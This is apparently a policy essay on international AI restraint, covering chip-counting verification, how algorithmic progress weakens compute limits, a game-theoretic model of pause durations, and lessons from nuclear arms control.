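Private developers could make restraint easier by asking for it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, then coordinate a slowdown among democratic countries and eventually with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected the proposal, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. In 1949 scientists advised against the hydrogen bomb and the president overruled them. Unlike those scientists, the men asking for restraint in 2026 owned or ran the projects, but they still would not stop unless the others did too.

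A company's work can also alarm a foreign government that assumes the state is behind it. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Commercial value is a more serious obstacle. States have mostly given up weapons they could replace, and Nixon's government lost no export industry when it abandoned germ weapons. AI companies, however, build on a market that already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A government that limits AI gives up income, medical research and other benefits as well as military power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty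 dealt with a smaller version of this problem by letting members keep civilian reactors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would similarly keep today's safe applications available and halt only dangerous advances.

Rapid AI progress leaves diplomats little time to agree on limits. The best score on a broad index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. By comparison, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took twelve years to agree to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons.

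Uncertainty about the payoff from superintelligence could encourage restraint or undermine it. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to start a war over it, but they also have no reason to accept burdensome limits. The hydrogen bomb's most useful feature for enforcing limits was that nobody could trust it without a test explosion, which rivals would detect. AI lacks this feature, because a company can train and test a model inside a building without anyone outside noticing.

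AI shares some features with the cases in which restraint was easier. Two countries lead the field, as two did when the superpowers limited their missiles, and the technology may endanger its owner, as germ weapons did. As in some of those cases, it may also depend on a physical input that outsiders can count.

### Why count chips?

A limit on what AI can do would be very hard to check from outside. The same program can write a bank's software or break into its systems, and a copy fits on a few disks. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI falls in the dead zone because its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, and the civilian ones are so widespread. But training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors could look for.

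*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares such chips with nuclear material. A verification system could be built on the chips.

1. Each state declares its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Inspectors check the count and look for tampering.
3. The chips keep a log of their activity that nobody can alter without leaving traces.
4. Inspectors use the logs to check that no training run broke the agreed rules.
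5. Intelligence agencies look for data centres that a state has not declared.

A treaty could limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. The 2025 proposal for an agreement on superintelligence would do this through a coalition led by the United States and China.

Baker is cautiously optimistic because nuclear inspections improved over time. The strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. Earlier versions did much worse, as in Iraq, and governments strengthened them only after they failed. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can strengthen later.

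The good record is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Baker acknowledges, neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to hide large numbers of extra long-range missiles, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught them. Baker's optimism also depends on engineers developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owners' data. If they fail, the trade-off between transparency and security could block an AI treaty, as it blocked several during the Cold War.

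### What better algorithms do to a chip limit

A bomb takes about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, but the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability is falling quickly. Barnett (2025) cites an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of between 16 and 60, based on models from 2023 to 2025.

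These rates have very different consequences for inspectors. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a state could build the same system with about 3,700 chips after three years. If it falls sixfold a year, the state would need about 460, and if it falls 16-fold, only about 24, which would fit in an ordinary office. Inspectors might find a secret site with 3,700 chips but could not expect to find every group of 24.

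Evidence from inside the companies supports the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent gains in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders had generally assumed that they used more. METR, a research group that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

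This is a particular problem for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would make their AI research more open. The plan assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to exploit that research. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that unwatched clusters may soon be large enough, if they are not already. Another user replied that the phrase "most" models does not rule out that the strongest ones used more than 10^26 operations.

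Governments could lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. But each reduction covers more companies and smaller sites, and better algorithms will make the new threshold less effective too.

Measuring something other than computation is also difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before companies train it further on particular skills. Kaplan objected that this further training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of ability and o1 scored 142.5. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137,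 before o3, which scored 149.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models and auditors who work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also tracking how much of the research AI does by itself. An American company might accept American auditors, but Chinese auditors would learn the methods that produced the lead, so these checks would fit a domestic law better than a treaty between rivals.

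A limit on chips could delay far more capable AI, but it probably could not last for decades as limits on fissile material have. Barnett points out that researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so the limit may slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

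### How long could a pause last?

The economist Li Gan has tried to estimate that time in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower who agree to stop improving their most capable AI. The follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. Those ideas run out as it closes the gap, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

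During the pause both sides keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has only those months to discover the project and respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

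Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A cheat whose rival finds out in time ends up in the race. Cheating does not pay if the chance of discovery, q, satisfies

3.2 − 2.2q ≤ 2.5

which means q must be at least 32%. Inspectors who would make m discoveries a month on average find a project within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw), so m has to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for an m above 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, and w falls below that 18.9 months into the pause.

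| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

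Plan A would pause development for five years. By this reasoning, it would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards, such as a limit on new chips. If neither side added chips, the time to respond would not shrink.

The dates are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values a country puts on survival and control, and different values would change every date. The model includes the resources needed for monitoring but leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might expose, which are central to Coe and Vaynman's account. It also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced level first.

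Gan's most surprising result is that fear of losing control of AI can make a pause harder to enforce, even though it makes the pause more valuable. A pause holds only if each side believes the other would start racing again after catching it cheating. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of risk, a race started at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than race, so its threat to race is not credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. Nuclear deterrence has a similar weakness, since carrying out the threat would be ruinous for both sides.

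### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it went ahead with building powerful AI. It could try to convince other states that it would never use the AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first.

They find two problems with such promises. A country that gains overwhelming power no longer needs to fear the penalties that kept it honest. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds. Spending money to show good faith does not help, because an aggressive government would pay the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough. A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word would be better in principle, but it would have to be worth more than world domination.

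The United States could instead build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. Rivals would have to check that the known systems refused, that nobody had since removed the refusal, and that no secret systems existed. Counting chips would help only with the last check. Patell and Guest still think several partial measures together might reassure a rival that already doubted the danger.

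### A technology that is not only a weapon

The long period without nuclear war is very weak evidence about restraint in using AI. Everyone would know if a state had exploded a nuclear weapon, and a taboo can form around an act that is so easy to recognise. Companies and armies already use AI every day, and a state could exploit a lead through espionage, persuasion and faster economic growth without doing anything that others would recognise as first use.

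The evidence on whether governments build decisive weapons is more relevant, but there is little of it. Only the atomic and hydrogen bombs offered a great power a plausible decisive lead, and the United States built both. No government has had to decide whether to build a weapon that it thought was both decisive and beyond its control. Gas and germs could harm the side that used them, but the governments that gave them up did not expect either to decide a war.

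Past treaties are also a poor guide to limiting a whole technology. Governments could separate gas and nuclear weapons, or the material for them, from civilian products, but a civilian AI product may itself provide the decisive advantage. The failed Baruch Plan is a closer match because it would have put a whole industry under international ownership.

The evidence about inspections does carry over to far more capable AI, because it concerns what rivals can see. Agreements have been easier to reach when inspections could reveal cheating before it gave the cheater an advantage, and revealed little else. Those conditions would matter just as much for data centres as they did for missile factories, though better algorithms may make them harder to meet.

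Rivals have also cooperated in ways that need no inspectors. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods of keeping AI under control for the same reason. But those methods would also make AI more useful as a weapon, because its owner could control it.
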